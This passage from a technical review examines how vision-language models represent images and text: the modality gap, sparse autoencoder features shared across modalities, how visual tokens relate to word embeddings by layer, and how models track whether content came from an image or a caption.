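A rough calculation suggests that this effect is too small to explain the baseball result. According to Dhimoïla and colleagues, the average image and the average caption from COCO are 0.82 apart in the smaller CLIP model, where embeddings have length 1, so a is 0.41. With eight equally strong features at right angles to one another and to m, t is about 0.16. The image and text directions of each concept would then be only 0.05 apart, much less than 0.42. An SAE could put more of the offset into some features than others, so the calculation does not rule out an offset for any particular pair.

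Researchers could easily test for a constant offset by subtracting the average image embedding from every image embedding and the average caption embedding from every caption embedding, then repeating the procedure of Lee and colleagues. If the distances fell to the noise baseline, a constant offset would explain them. Researchers could also use an SAE with a single set of directions for both modalities and a separate constant for each. Kaushik and colleagues built an SAE of this form, but they also trained it to share features, so their results do not isolate the effect of the separate constants.

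Lee and colleagues prove that if images and captions do not match perfectly, at least one concept must have two directions, one for images and one for text. The proof can't establish whether multimodal models store concepts separately, because the model it uses has no offset between images and text. Without an offset, any difference between an image and its caption has to appear in the directions.

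The offset could also differ from concept to concept. Baseball pictures might contain c + u and baseball captions c + v, with u and v always accompanying c. This is mathematically the same as having two directions, φ = c + u and ψ = c + v. Dhimoïla and colleagues use this equivalence to build synthetic data from two sets of features that produce exactly the same embeddings. One set has shared features with small modality-specific additions, and the other has separate features for images and text. One description is clearly the right one only when the image and text versions are almost identical or about as different as the data allow.

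When the image and text directions for a concept partly overlap, only the model's behaviour can help show whether they represent the same concept. If the text direction changes how the model interprets images about as well as the image direction does, the two directions share something that the model uses. If the shared component c has the full effect alone and the remainder of the image direction, u, has none, it makes sense to treat them as one concept with an addition in the image version. If u has effects of its own, the image version of the concept contains something that the text version lacks.

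### Inside generative models

The results so far come from encoders that turn a whole image or caption into one vector, nearly all of them contrastive. Lee and colleagues leave generative models such as LLaVA to future work, and Dhimoïla and colleagues call it an open question whether their findings hold for such models.

SAE studies of language backbones have found features shared between images and text, but they do not measure how often a concept has separate features for each. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) compared the features most active for images and for text about the same kind of object in LLaVA 1.5, and found some overlap for most kinds. In *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities*, Liao, Yang and Wei (2026) trained SAEs on image patches and text tokens together in Qwen2.5-VL. Some features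 were active on both, and a language model judged whether they meant the same thing in each. Training that favored features covering whole regions of an image raised the share with consistent meanings by 4.3 percent at layer 5. So in generative models, too, the amount of sharing depends partly on how the SAE is trained.

*Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (2026) compared directions derived from text with the centred hidden states of images in Gemma 3, without using an SAE. In early and late layers, matching concepts and images were reliably more similar than mismatched ones. The similarity values were erratic, so the comparison shows that the directions have something in common but not how much.

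The closest test of whether a generative model uses two directions for a concept, one for images and one for text, comes from Xing, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* They studied anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise in Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5 and Ministral-3. For each emotion, they averaged the hidden states about two-thirds of the way through the model, once over stories about the emotion and once over pictures of faces or scenes. They then subtracted the average over all six emotions, which removes any offset shared by all six. The text and image vectors for the same emotion still had a cosine similarity of only 0.15 to 0.31.

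Xing and colleagues next added these vectors to the hidden states of the visual tokens while the models processed images of faces. In Qwen3-VL, the image vectors raised the log-probability of the matching emotion by 4.96 on average and lowered that of the other emotions by 1.43. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect. In all three models, the text vectors had similar effects to the image vectors, although the two sets pointed in quite different directions.

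To find out why, they built a shared subspace of at most five dimensions from the vectors for all three models and all their sources of stories and pictures. They then split each Qwen3-VL vector into parts inside and outside this subspace. The inside part raised the matching emotion slightly more than the whole vector did, while the outside part had very little effect. On average, the vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.6 with their inside parts. Two vectors that agree completely inside the subspace and are unrelated outside it would therefore have a cosine similarity of 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, a little above the measured values. Most of the difference between the text and image vectors thus seems to lie outside the subspace, in the part that hardly affects which emotion the model names.

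One concept with modality-specific additions describes each of these six emotions better than two separate concepts do. But some of the additions may have little to do with modality. Xing and colleagues found that switching to a different set of stories or pictures changed the relationships among the emotions more than switching to a different model did. They tested the outside part mainly by its effect on naming emotions, so it could still matter for other questions about the same face, such as the person's age or the lighting in the photograph.

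## Image tokens that stay far from word embeddings

The projector gives visual tokens the same number of dimensions as word embeddings, but it does not have to place them near any word, and in most models the two groups stay apart for many layers. This separation is the modality gap inside the language backbone. Researchers disagree about whether the gap prevents the early layers from relating images to words, and much of the disagreement comes from differences in how they measure distance.

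### Measuring the gap at each layer

The simplest way to compare visual and text tokens is to average the hidden states of each kind at one layer and compare the two averages. Shukor and Cord (2024), in *Implicit Multimodal Alignment*, did this with cosine similarity in Vicuna, a 7-billion-parameter language model that they kept frozen while training projectors for images, video and sound. Visual tokens from different images were very similar to one another, as were text tokens from different texts, but visual and text tokens were much less similar to each other. Each modality occupied its own narrow cone, meaning that its vectors all pointed roughly the same way. Comparing averages can miss individual matches. When they took the most similar pair of tokens from each image and its caption, the similarity rose considerably in the middle layers.

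*MaLoRA* (2025) measures a distance instead:

G = ‖ mean(vᵢ / ‖vᵢ‖) − mean(tⱼ / ‖tⱼ‖) ‖

Here v and t are the key vectors of visual and text tokens. Attention uses key vectors to determine how much one token draws on another. G lies between 0 and 2. Because every vector is first scaled to length 1, G does not reflect differences in length, which can be large.

Huang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Deciphering Cross-Modal Alignment in Large Vision-Language Models with Modality Integration Rate*, keep the lengths. At each layer they scale the text hidden states to an average length of 1, multiply the visual ones by the same factor, and compute

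‖μᵥ − μₜ‖² + Tr(Σᵥ + Σₜ − 2(ΣᵥΣₜ)^½)

The first term compares the averages μ of the two groups, and the second compares their spread around those averages, described by the covariance matrices Σ. The Modality Integration Rate is the logarithm of their sum over all layers. In most of the models tested, the gap was wide in the first layers and had closed by the middle ones.

Huang and colleagues computed this number for COCO photographs with their own captions and, as a control, for the same photographs with unrelated news text. The scores were about the same, so the measure captures the difference between images and text in general, and a model could score well on it while confusing dogs with cats. It is still somewhat useful because models with a smaller gap after pretraining tended to do better on benchmarks after fine-tuning.

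### Text features as a ruler

Venhoff and colleagues asked at which layer visual tokens start to activate the features that the language model uses for text. They connected a frozen CLIP encoder to a frozen Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, and trained only a linear projector between them. Because the language model never changed, SAEs trained on its text hidden states still accurately described its features. The language model also could not develop new features for images, so the projector had to rely on the existing ones.

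At each of the 26 layers, they ran the visual tokens through the text SAE and measured the reconstruction error (the average of ‖h − SAE(h)‖²) and the share of the SAE's features that were active. For a third measure, they discarded features active on more than 5 percent of images, took the three strongest remaining features for each image, and asked GPT-4o whether any of their descriptions matched something in the picture. The baseline was plain text describing the image. All three measures converged around layer 18. In earlier layers, the SAE reconstructed visual tokens poorly, too many features were active, and the feature descriptions rarely matched the image.

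The reconstruction error is the least reliable of the three, because it grows with the square of a vector's length. If a visual token is ten times as long as a text token and the SAE misses the same share of both, the visual token's error is a hundred times as large. Shukor and Cord found that visual tokens were much longer than text tokens at the start of their models, so some of the early error may reflect length instead of unfamiliar content, and the descriptions are better evidence of a mismatch.

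The layer 18 result does not hold for every language model. *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* repeated the measurements with three language models. Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B showed the same late convergence, but in Llama-3.1-8B the visual tokens had high errors and too many active features at every layer. The language models could differ, or the cause could be their SAEs, which come from separate collections.

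### Training the mismatch away

The same paper introduces VISTA, a training method that adds the SAE's reconstruction error to the projector's loss:

loss = loss on text + (1/|M|) Σₗ ‖SAEₗ(vₗ) − vₗ‖²

where vₗ is a visual token's hidden state at layer l, and M is the set of layers where the term applies, in this case the first five. The encoder, the language model and the SAEs all stay frozen. With the extra term, visual tokens had about the same error and number of active features as text from the first layer onwards, in Llama as well as in the two Gemma models.

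A lower error is unsurprising because training optimized for it directly, so the feature descriptions are a better test. With Gemma-2-2B and DINOv2, a vision encoder that learned from images without captions, the share of images with a matching description roughly tripled on average across layers.

The effect on benchmarks depended on the language model. GQA asks questions about photographs that require several steps of reasoning, and POPE asks whether a given object is in the picture. Each cell gives the accuracy in percent without and with the extra term:

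| Language model | Vision encoder | GQA | POPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | CLIP | 43.0 → 41.0 | 81.6 → 79.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B | DINOv2 | 43.5 → 42.1 | 76.6 → 76.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B | CLIP | 49.6 → 44.2 | 83.1 → 76.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | DINOv2 | 47.4 → 47.3 | 83.8 → 83.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | CLIP | 41.3 → 44.5 | 76.3 → 79.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | DINOv2 | 41.0 → 51.6 | 76.6 → 84.2 |

Removing the early mismatch helped only in Llama, the one model in which the mismatch did not disappear by itself in later layers. A mismatch may do little harm as long as the model resolves it before producing an answer, but with only three language models, the pattern could be a coincidence.

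### When images enter at every layer

The late merging of images and text also depends on the visual tokens being in the input sequence. Suharitdamrong and colleagues trained models that instead feed the image into each layer separately, and in these models image and text vectors stayed apart at every depth. Each layer used its own projector to convert the same encoder outputs, and the image vectors never attended to one another.

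The model could still use the images despite this separation. The version that adds image vectors to the language model's existing attention came close to the input-sequence design on most benchmarks and occasionally beat it, but fell clearly behind on reading text and on video. Suharitdamrong and colleagues attribute the weaker results to a loss of fine detail and to the lack of attention between image vectors, so there is little reason to think the separation itself caused them. Their evidence for the separation is rather coarse, since it consists of plots that compress each hidden state to three dimensions.

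### Comparing visual tokens with words in context

Krojer and colleagues argue that earlier studies were wrong to compare visual tokens with rows of the embedding table, because each row represents a word in isolation. "Bank" has the same embedding in a sentence about rivers and in one about loans, and only the layers of the language model separate the two meanings. A visual token comes from a vision encoder that combines information from the whole image, so it may have more in common with a word that the language model has already processed in its sentence.

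Krojer and colleagues' method, LatentLens, therefore searches stored hidden states of caption words from eight layers. For each visual token, it finds the five hidden states with the highest cosine similarity across these layers, and GPT-5 judges whether any of the five words fits the patch. On average across the 15 models, LatentLens found a fitting word for 68 percent of visual tokens, compared with 32 percent for the nearest rows of the embedding table and 24 percent for the logit lens.

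The judge was lenient in also accepting words for related ideas and for things elsewhere in the image. But it still rejected most of the logit lens's words, and it agreed substantially with human raters on 1,020 cases. The result also held for purely linear projectors and for DINOv2, so neither a complex projector nor an encoder trained on captions is necessary. It was weaker in the larger models Qwen2.5-VL-32B and LLaVA-NeXT-34B, where only 33 to 35 percent of visual tokens had a fitting word. The method may explain some of this. In *Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics*, Feucht, Krojer and colleagues (2026) built a lens from attention heads that read printed words. It scored 40.5 points higher on LLaVA-NeXT-34B and found meaningful words from layer 0.

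A much stricter test gives a much lower number. In *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?*, Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026) looked only at patches inside the box around a labelled object and checked whether the nearest word embeddings included the label. They did for about 2 percent of the patches at the input and around 10 percent after the seventh layer. A patch that shows a dog's collar would fail this test if its nearest word was "leather", though the judge used by Krojer and colleagues would probably accept it. The words nearest to a visual token thus rarely include the object's label, but they are often related to the picture.

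### The Mid-Layer Leap

LatentLens also records which layer the nearest text comes from. Visual tokens at the input tend to resemble text from later layers rather than the first ones. In a model that combines the SigLIP encoder with the language model OLMo-7B, most of their nearest neighbours came from layer 8. In one that combines SigLIP with Qwen2-7B, most came from layer 16, whichever layer the visual tokens were at. Krojer and colleagues call this the Mid-Layer Leap, and they also found it in all six publicly released models they tested.

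The leap helps reconcile their results with those of Venhoff and colleagues, who always compared visual tokens with text features from the same layer. If a visual token at layer 2 resembles text at layer 10, an SAE trained on layer-2 text will describe it badly, even though the language model has suitable features in later layers. By the middle layers, the text representations have come to resemble the visual tokens, and the same SAE method starts to work. This account is plausible but untested on Gemma-2-2B, which was not among the 15 models.

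It also requires visual tokens to change little in the early layers, and several studies have found this. A simple explanation is that their vectors are long. Each layer adds an update to the hidden state. An update of length 1 at right angles to the hidden state turns it by 45 degrees if the hidden state has length 1, but by only about 3 degrees if it has length 20. Fan and colleagues tested this explanation by shrinking the visual tokens to a hundredth of their length before the first layer. The early layers then changed them about as much as they change text tokens, and the model understood images less well.

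Fan and colleagues also retrained LLaVA-1.5 so that visual tokens skipped the early layers. The average benchmark score was 53.3 when the tokens entered at layer 5 and 51.3 when they entered at layer 10, compared with 52.7 for the original model. The first few layers of this model seem to add little to the visual tokens, as one would expect if the tokens already resemble text from deeper in the model.

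In *Process then Retrieve*, Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues (2026) argue that visual representations barely change across layers. In PaliGemma-3B, an 18-layer model from Google, they replaced the hidden states of layers 15 to 17 with those of layers 2 to 4. This changed the model's output distribution by an average KL divergence of 0.20 when they did it to the visual tokens, compared with 34.23 for the text tokens. Identical distributions have a KL divergence of 0.

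The contrast is less impressive than it looks because the text tokens include the last position in the sequence, from which the model computes its answer, so overwriting them in the final layers is bound to ruin the output. The visual tokens may also matter little by layer 15 because the text tokens already contain the relevant information from them. The same replacement in the middle layers had a larger effect, 0.89, which fits this second explanation.

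### Making images from words

*Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* tests for a link between images and text by building a picture from a word. It takes the hidden state of a word such as "Jupiter" at one layer of Gemma 3 4B and subtracts the average over 100 assorted words. It then adjusts the pixels of a plain grey image step by step so that the image's hidden states at that layer, minus those of plain grey, point in the same direction as the word's. Random shifts and noise during the process discourage patterns that would work only for this exact model.

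GPT-5, which played no part in making the pictures, often recognised them. If images and text were unrelated at that layer, the pictures should look like noise to any other model. When the question named the category, as in "What animal is in the image?", GPT-5 identified the right concept from the layer 1 pictures for more than half of the animals, about 70 percent of the seasons and half of the activities. The animals are stronger evidence than the seasons, because with only four seasons a guess would be right a quarter of the time. Animals were also the only category that GPT-5 recognised reliably without the hint. It failed to recognise pictures for famous people and nationalities at almost every layer.

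Some of the pictures contained the concept's written name instead of its likeness. These still show a link between words and images at layer 1, but linking a word to its printed form is a narrower finding than linking it to the concept's appearance. The paper does not give the proportion of such pictures.

Recognition dropped to nearly zero at layers 15 and 20 of Gemma 3 and partly recovered in later layers. InternVL3-8B, which was tested only on animals, showed no such drop. A failure to produce a recognisable picture may just mean that the search through possible images failed, so the results set only a lower limit on how much images and text have in common.

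### Distant and still readable

A small example shows how visual tokens can be far from words and still contain them. Suppose hidden states have three coordinates, which stand for "dog", "cat" and "this is an image":

- the word "dog" is (1, 0, 0)
- a patch showing a dog is (1, 0, 5)
- a patch showing a cat is (0, 1, 5)

By cosine similarity, the dog patch is much closer to the cat patch (25/26, or 0.96) than to the word "dog" (1/√26, or 0.20). But the dog patch and the word "dog" have the same first coordinate. They differ only in the third, a constant offset that every patch shares and that a probe could use to tell patches from words.

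Different measurements give different impressions of this example. The average patch and the average word are far apart. A text SAE with features for "dog" and "cat" but none for the offset would reconstruct the dog patch, (1, 0, 5), as (1, 0, 0). It would lose 25/26 of the patch's squared length, an error of 96 percent, even though its "dog" feature had exactly the right strength. Centring removes the offset by subtracting the average patch from each patch and the average word from each word. The average patch is (0.5, 0.5, 5) and, if "cat" is (0, 1, 0), the average word is (0.5, 0.5, 0). The dog patch and the word "dog" then both become (0.5, −0.5, 0), with a cosine similarity of 1. This is why the image-making experiment could find a link at layer 1 that an uncentred comparison might miss.

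A search for nearest neighbours works even without centring. Write a visual token as v = c + o, where c is its content and o is an offset at right angles to every text vector r. Then

cos(v, r) = c·r / (‖v‖ ‖r‖)

The offset appears only in ‖v‖, which is the same for every candidate word, so it lowers all the similarities by the same factor and leaves their order unchanged. In the example, the dog patch scores 0.20 with "dog" and 0 with "cat", so LatentLens would return "dog". But a real offset is unlikely to be at right angles to all text, and any overlap would favour some words over others.

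Despite the contrary evidence, visual tokens therefore do lie far from text in the early layers, at least in models that put them in the input sequence. However, these early visual tokens contain some information that the language model could relate to words. The nearest-neighbour results do not show whether the model uses this information.

### What a constant offset leaves out

The example is too simple. A constant offset would not fully explain the feature descriptions that Venhoff and colleagues checked, because the features it activated would fire on nearly all images. Their 5 percent filter would have removed those features, leaving "dog" near the top of the list. The offset could still push the right feature below the SAE's threshold if that feature's direction pointed slightly away from the offset. The Mid-Layer Leap is another possible cause.

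Some visual tokens are also far from word embeddings because they carry no information about the image. Fan and colleagues found that about 40 percent of the visual tokens in LLaVA-1.5 were nearly identical from one image to the next. Some of these, known as sink tokens, either have unusually large values in the vision encoder or receive a lot of attention in the language model without carrying information about the image. The rest, which Fan and colleagues call dead tokens, make up about 30 percent of all visual tokens. They receive little attention and lie far from text. Deleting them raised the average benchmark score from 52.7 to 53.7, while deleting the same number of other tokens at random lowered it to 50.1. A gap averaged over all visual tokens therefore includes both informative tokens that have an offset and tokens that could be removed.

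Evidence from contrastive encoders such as CLIP is mixed on whether the gap between images and captions is just a constant offset. Chowers, Barzelay and Naparstek (2026), in *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?*, prove that under certain conditions contrastive training separates images and captions by one constant vector at right angles to the embeddings, as in the example. In many real models, they could move one modality towards the average of the other without losing accuracy. But *The Geometry of Compromise* (2026) reports that subtracting the averages cut the distance between them by 97 percent and left matching images and captions with an average cosine similarity of only about 0.3. In the example, the similarity would have risen to 1. Part of the remaining difference is probably due to captions omitting much of what a picture shows. *One Geometry, Different Outcomes* (2026) points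 out that subtracting an offset, deleting a whole coordinate and rescaling the result are different operations, so success with one is little evidence that the others will work.

Steering results pose the most serious difficulty for the offset account. If a dog patch is the word "dog" plus an offset, then adding the text direction for "cat" should change the model's answer. *Interpretability Transfer* tried such replacements on 100 images, editing the object's patches in the first three layers of Gemma-2-2B. With DINOv2, 97 of the 100 edits failed after ordinary training, but only 13 failed after training with the extra SAE term. With CLIP, failures rose from 78 to 89 when the extra term was added. The paper attributes the CLIP result to the encoder's tendency to store information about an object in patches elsewhere in the image. In CLIP, the token that most strongly activated an object's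 feature lay within the object's box only 20 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent for DINOv2.

The 97 failures suggest that in the early layers of an ordinarily trained model, text directions have little effect on how the model interprets a visual token. Later layers may differ, since the text vectors for emotions that Xing and colleagues added about two-thirds of the way through their models worked nearly as well as image vectors. The failures could also be due to the strength of the edits, which was the same in both versions of the model. If ordinary training produces visual tokens with larger norms, the same edit changes them proportionally less. Repeating the edits at several strengths, scaled to each token's norm, would show which explanation is right.

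## Features that mark where an input came from

Suppose a prompt contains a photograph of a dog on a beach, the caption "A cat sleeps on a sofa" and the question "What is in the image?" To answer, the model has to recognise both animals and keep track of which one came from the picture. Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2026), in *Source-Modality Monitoring in Vision-Language Models*, call this ability source-modality monitoring, a term they adapt from research on human memory. The distance between visual tokens and word embeddings could help a model do this, or it could be a by-product of training that the model never uses.

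### Mismatched images and captions

Hua and colleagues built prompts of this kind from COCO and Flickr30k, another collection of captioned photographs. They paired each photograph with a caption unlike any of its own five. The model answered a question about one source, such as "What is in the image?" or "What does the caption say?" For all but one model, they tested each pair in both orders. GPT-5.4-mini classified each answer as coming from the image, the caption or neither, and its labels matched those of human raters on 88 of 100 answers.

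Their main measure is selectivity. Among the answers that match one of the two sources, it is

selectivity = (share from the requested source) − (share from the other source)

A model that uses the right source 90 times out of 100 scores 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Guessing gives 0, and always using the wrong source gives −1.

Hua and colleagues tested 11 open models. InstructBLIP-7B scored below 0, perhaps because it always places the image before the text. The other ten scored above 0, with Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-32B close to 1. Scores were generally higher for larger models and for models that use modality markers, special tokens that show where an image begins and ends. But the models with markers are also newer, so the markers may not be why they scored higher.

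Even the best models made mistakes. One photograph showed a building with a slogan on its front, and its mismatched caption described a woman cooking. When asked for the caption, Qwen2.5-VL-32B repeated the slogan.

### Tokens and labels

A model could tell the sources apart by the tokens themselves or by the labels around them. Hua and colleagues sampled 200 visual tokens and 200 caption tokens before the first layer of the language backbone. Cosine similarity averaged 0.21 between tokens of the same modality and 0.02 between visual and caption tokens. A linear probe distinguished the two kinds with an average accuracy of 99.9 percent on tokens outside its training set. Accuracy fell to 49.1 percent when they shuffled the probe's modality labels, so the procedure did not inflate the result.

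This clean separation is unsurprising because visual tokens and word embeddings have different origins, but it means that information about an input's source is available from the start.

Hua and colleagues then changed the labels in three of the best models, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, Gemma-3-12B and InternVL3-14B:

| Condition | Before the image | Before the caption | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary labels | "Dax:" | "Wug:" | Nearly perfect in Qwen and Gemma, lower but well above 0 in InternVL3 |
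| Markers removed | Nothing | Nothing | Lower than normal, but above 0 |
| Markers swapped | "Caption:" | The image marker | Lower than normal, but above 0 |

In the first condition, the question asked for the content of "Dax" or "Wug". Neither word is associated with pictures, so the models must have used the labels. If they also relied on labels alone in ordinary prompts, swapping the labels would change selectivity from near 1 to near −1. It did not, because the visual tokens still differed from text, and the models could match the word "image" to them despite the wrong label.

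The average hides a large difference between the two questions. Without the right markers, the models still answered questions about the image well, but their selectivity on questions about the caption fell to about 0, and below 0 in InternVL3. A simple preference for images can't explain this, because a model that described the image whatever the question would score 1 on image questions and −1 on caption questions, which averages to 0. A model that always answered image questions correctly and guessed on caption questions would average 0.5, so a positive average doesn't show that the model can still identify the caption.

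Removing or swapping the markers lowers selectivity more for captions because the prompt also contains other text, such as the question and instructions, and nothing about the words "a person riding a horse" identifies them as a caption. Hua and colleagues tested this explanation by calling the same words "text" or "document" instead. With "text", removing or swapping the markers made little difference in Qwen and Gemma and somewhat more in InternVL3. With "document", it lowered selectivity a lot, as it had with "caption". So the models can recognise text without a marker, but they need one to identify which piece of text the user means.

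### Where the source is written

The markers might serve only as reference points that the model looks back to when it answers, or they might change the hidden states of the tokens that follow. To find out which, Hua and colleagues ran the models on normal prompts and saved the hidden states of the image and caption tokens. They then removed the markers, ran the models again and restored the saved hidden states.

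In Gemma and Qwen, selectivity on caption questions rose from about 0 to about 0.6. InternVL3 improved less. The hidden states of the caption words therefore contain some information from the label, which the model can use after the label is gone. The recovery was incomplete, so the model probably also uses the markers directly. The caption words may carry information closer to "this is the caption" than to "this is text", since the models had little need for a label for "text".

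Hua and colleagues also tried to reverse the attribution. They added one learned vector to the image part of the prompt and another to the caption part, either at the markers or at the content tokens. They kept the model's weights fixed and trained the vectors on 4,000 COCO examples to make the model report the source it had not been asked for. On 100 new examples, vectors at the markers pushed Qwen's selectivity close to −1 across many early and middle layers, a much stronger effect than swapping the markers. Vectors at the content tokens also pushed it below 0.

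The effect weakened in later layers in all three models, and in Gemma it had disappeared by the middle layers. By then the model may already have used the source information to select an answer, which would leave little for the vectors to change.

Training can find a vector that produces the desired output even if it doesn't resemble the model's normal signal. For comparison, Hua and colleagues therefore trained single vectors at the first and last tokens of the prompt. These also caused many wrong attributions in Qwen and InternVL3, though usually fewer than the vectors at the markers. The edited models also lost fluency. When asked for a caption, Qwen instead described the picture as "A of food on table." The experiment shows where attribution is easy to disrupt, but Hua and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't isolate a direction that represents modality.

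Markers can also carry information about an image's content. *The Narrow Gate* (2024) found that in Chameleon and Emu3, a similar native model, information about the whole image reached the text mainly through the single marker that closes the image. In LLaVA and three other models, it flowed through many visual tokens. Editing the closing marker in Chameleon could therefore change the information the model has about the image, as well as which source it names.

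### Removing the modality direction

The modality direction can be computed without training a vector towards any particular answer. The usual method is a difference of means:

m = (μ_image − μ_text) / ‖μ_image − μ_text‖

where μ_image and μ_text are the average representations of image tokens and text tokens. To remove this direction from a hidden state h, a researcher subtracts the part of h that lies along it:

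h ← h − α(h·m)m

Setting α = 1 removes the whole component, and α = 0.5 removes half of it. In the earlier example with coordinates for "dog", "cat" and "this is an image", full removal would set the third coordinate to 0.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, did this in 10 models from six families while the models solved text-only problems. In one task, navigate, the model has to work out whether a series of steps and turns leads back to the start. Another task involves questions about a row of coloured objects. As controls, the researchers used logic problems that need no mental picture, such as working out whether a combination of "true" and "false" is true.

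| Model | Layers | Spatial task, accuracy in percent | Control task, change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon-7B | 5 | Navigate: 42.0 → 14.4 | True/false expressions: +5.6 |
| Emu3 | 0–7 | Navigate: 41.6 → 0.0 | True/false expressions: −20.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0–8 | Coloured objects: 81.3 → 52.7 | Puzzles about liars: +1.3 |

They removed the full component in Chameleon and Qwen3-VL and half of it in Emu3. No random direction reproduced the effect in any of the three models. In a further test on Chameleon, random directions that removed equally large parts of the hidden state also failed to reproduce it.

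The results on the navigate task are hard to interpret. The answer is always yes or no, so guessing should score about 50 percent, but both Chameleon and Emu3 started below that. Emu3's fall to 0 suggests that it stopped giving usable answers. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that Chameleon's scores on yes/no tasks changed partly because the model shifted which answers it gave. Qwen3-VL-8B's navigate score hardly changed, and the 32-billion-parameter version's score rose by 39 points in one test.

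Their perspective-taking problems give better evidence. Each describes a scene in words and gives four options for where something would be from another viewpoint. Removing the direction lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy from 59.3 to 27.3 percent on the easier problems and from 68.7 to 26.0 percent on the harder ones, close to the 25 percent expected from guessing. The model still completed nearly all its answers, and random directions changed accuracy by at most 4 points.

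The size of the effect depended heavily on the procedure. On the coloured-object questions, removing the direction at layer 8 alone lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy by about 76 points, while removing it at layers 0 to 8 lowered it by only 29. The loss over layers 0 to 8 rose to 78 points when Zhang and colleagues computed the direction from photographs instead of random pixels. Removing the direction also lowered accuracy on a non-spatial task, tracking the colours of objects through 12 repaintings, from 96 to 44 percent.

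### What removal says about a source flag

These experiments show that the modality direction matters for some text problems, but probably not because it marks where each token came from. Every token in a text-only prompt has the same source, so a source flag would have the same value throughout and could not help the model follow a route. Two other explanations fit better. Text tokens may differ along this direction in ways that help with the task, or removing the direction may shift all text hidden states away from their usual region, so that later layers process them badly.

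Zhang and colleagues favour the first explanation, because adding the same vector to every token at layer 8 of Qwen3-VL-8B changed accuracy by at most 1.2 points. However, the strongest shift they list is 10, while from layer 6 onwards the image and text averages in Qwen3-VL are at least 786 apart. If both numbers use the same units, the shift was far too small to test the second explanation. A better test would replace each token's component along the direction with the average for text, which would remove the differences between tokens along that direction and keep text tokens in their usual region.

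A test on a text-only model also suggests that the modality direction does more than mark where an input came from. Zhang and colleagues took the direction from Qwen2.5-VL and removed it from Qwen2.5-7B, a language model of the same family trained without images. Spatial accuracy fell 18.5 points more than control accuracy. Qwen2.5-7B processes only text, so it must use the direction for something other than distinguishing images from text.

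Chameleon's direction had almost no effect in the text-only LLaMA-7B, where the score on navigate fell by 2 points. Zhang and colleagues conclude that multimodal training introduced this use of the direction in Chameleon. But Meta trained Chameleon from scratch, so there is little reason to expect a direction from it to represent the same thing in LLaMA.

### Length and other side effects

A linear probe that separates images from text may rely mainly on the length of the vectors. *The Unseen Bias* (Li, Xue and colleagues, 2025) reports an average vector length of 40 for visual tokens and 1.08 for word embeddings in LLaVA-1.5, and 57 and 0.86 in Qwen2.5-VL. In the models that Krojer and colleagues tested, the vectors for visual tokens were often 10 to 100 times as long as those for text tokens.

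A linear probe can exploit the length of visual tokens when they also share a direction, even though it can't measure length directly. Hua and colleagues found an average cosine similarity of 0.325 between visual tokens, which implies a cosine of about √0.325 = 0.57 between a typical visual token and the average image direction. A visual token of length 40 then has a component of about 23 along that direction, while a word embedding of length 1 has a component of at most 1. Any cut-off between 1 and 23 would separate them.

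The model itself has much less access to length. Most current language models normalise a hidden state before each layer's calculations. Leaving out a tiny constant, the common version is

norm(h) = g · h / √(average of the squared entries of h)

where g is a learned scale for each entry. If h becomes 40 times as long, the numerator and the denominator both grow by a factor of 40, and the result stays the same. The layer's attention therefore receives the same input. Length still affects how quickly a hidden state changes direction from layer to layer, but it is a poor candidate for a flag that the first layer could read.

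Li, Xue and colleagues also trained models without the difference in length between visual tokens and word embeddings, by adding a layer after the projector that scaled the visual tokens to match. With Llama-3.2-3B, the average benchmark score rose from 59.0 to 62.0. With Qwen2.5-7B, results were mixed at first, but most scores rose slightly after the researchers corrected a problem with the training signal. Models evidently don't need the difference in length to answer ordinary questions about images. But these benchmarks did not test whether the models could tell an image from a conflicting caption, and existing models might still use length indirectly.

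The difference in direction remains after normalisation, and the first layer responds to it. In *VisiPruner*, Fan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found that value vectors, which attention copies from one token to another, differ between image and text tokens in the first layer of LLaVA-1.5. When they hid all visual tokens from the text in that layer, the average benchmark score fell from 72.6 to 65.2. But directing all the attention on the image to one randomly chosen visual token made no meaningful difference. They conclude that the first layer needs a visual token to absorb spare attention, regardless of what that token shows. So the model can depend on a difference between modalities without using it to record where information came from.

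Differences in vector length can also distort the modality direction. In Janus-Pro, a DeepSeek model that both reads and generates images, the average visual token vector at the input to the backbone was about eight times as long as the average text token vector. Zhang and colleagues removed half of the resulting direction from the first eight layers. The model then got every true/false expression wrong and answered "Yes" to every navigate question. Its navigate score rose to 98.4 percent, but the increase isn't evidence of better reasoning because the model gave the same answer every time.

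A model may have more than one modality direction. In Chameleon-7B, Zhang and colleagues computed one direction from the table of symbol embeddings and another from hidden states in full prompts with images. The two had a cosine similarity of about 0.2 at layer 5, yet removing either one harmed navigate more than the control. In Chameleon-30B, they tried seven methods of estimating the direction from the embedding table or artificial inputs, and none produced a selective effect. When they instead used real photographs in full prompts, removing the direction from the middle layers lowered the navigate score from 57.6 to 24.0 percent and left the control almost unchanged. If removing a direction has no selective effect, the researcher may therefore just have estimated the wrong direction.

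### Testing for a flag

A researcher can establish that a feature works as a source flag by changing the feature, leaving the content alone, and checking whether the model attributes the content to a different source. The probe and the cosine similarities don't change the feature. Removing the modality direction during text-only reasoning does, but that experiment has only one source and measures task accuracy. Matching the lengths of visual and text tokens is similarly limited because the experiment measures general performance rather than source attribution.

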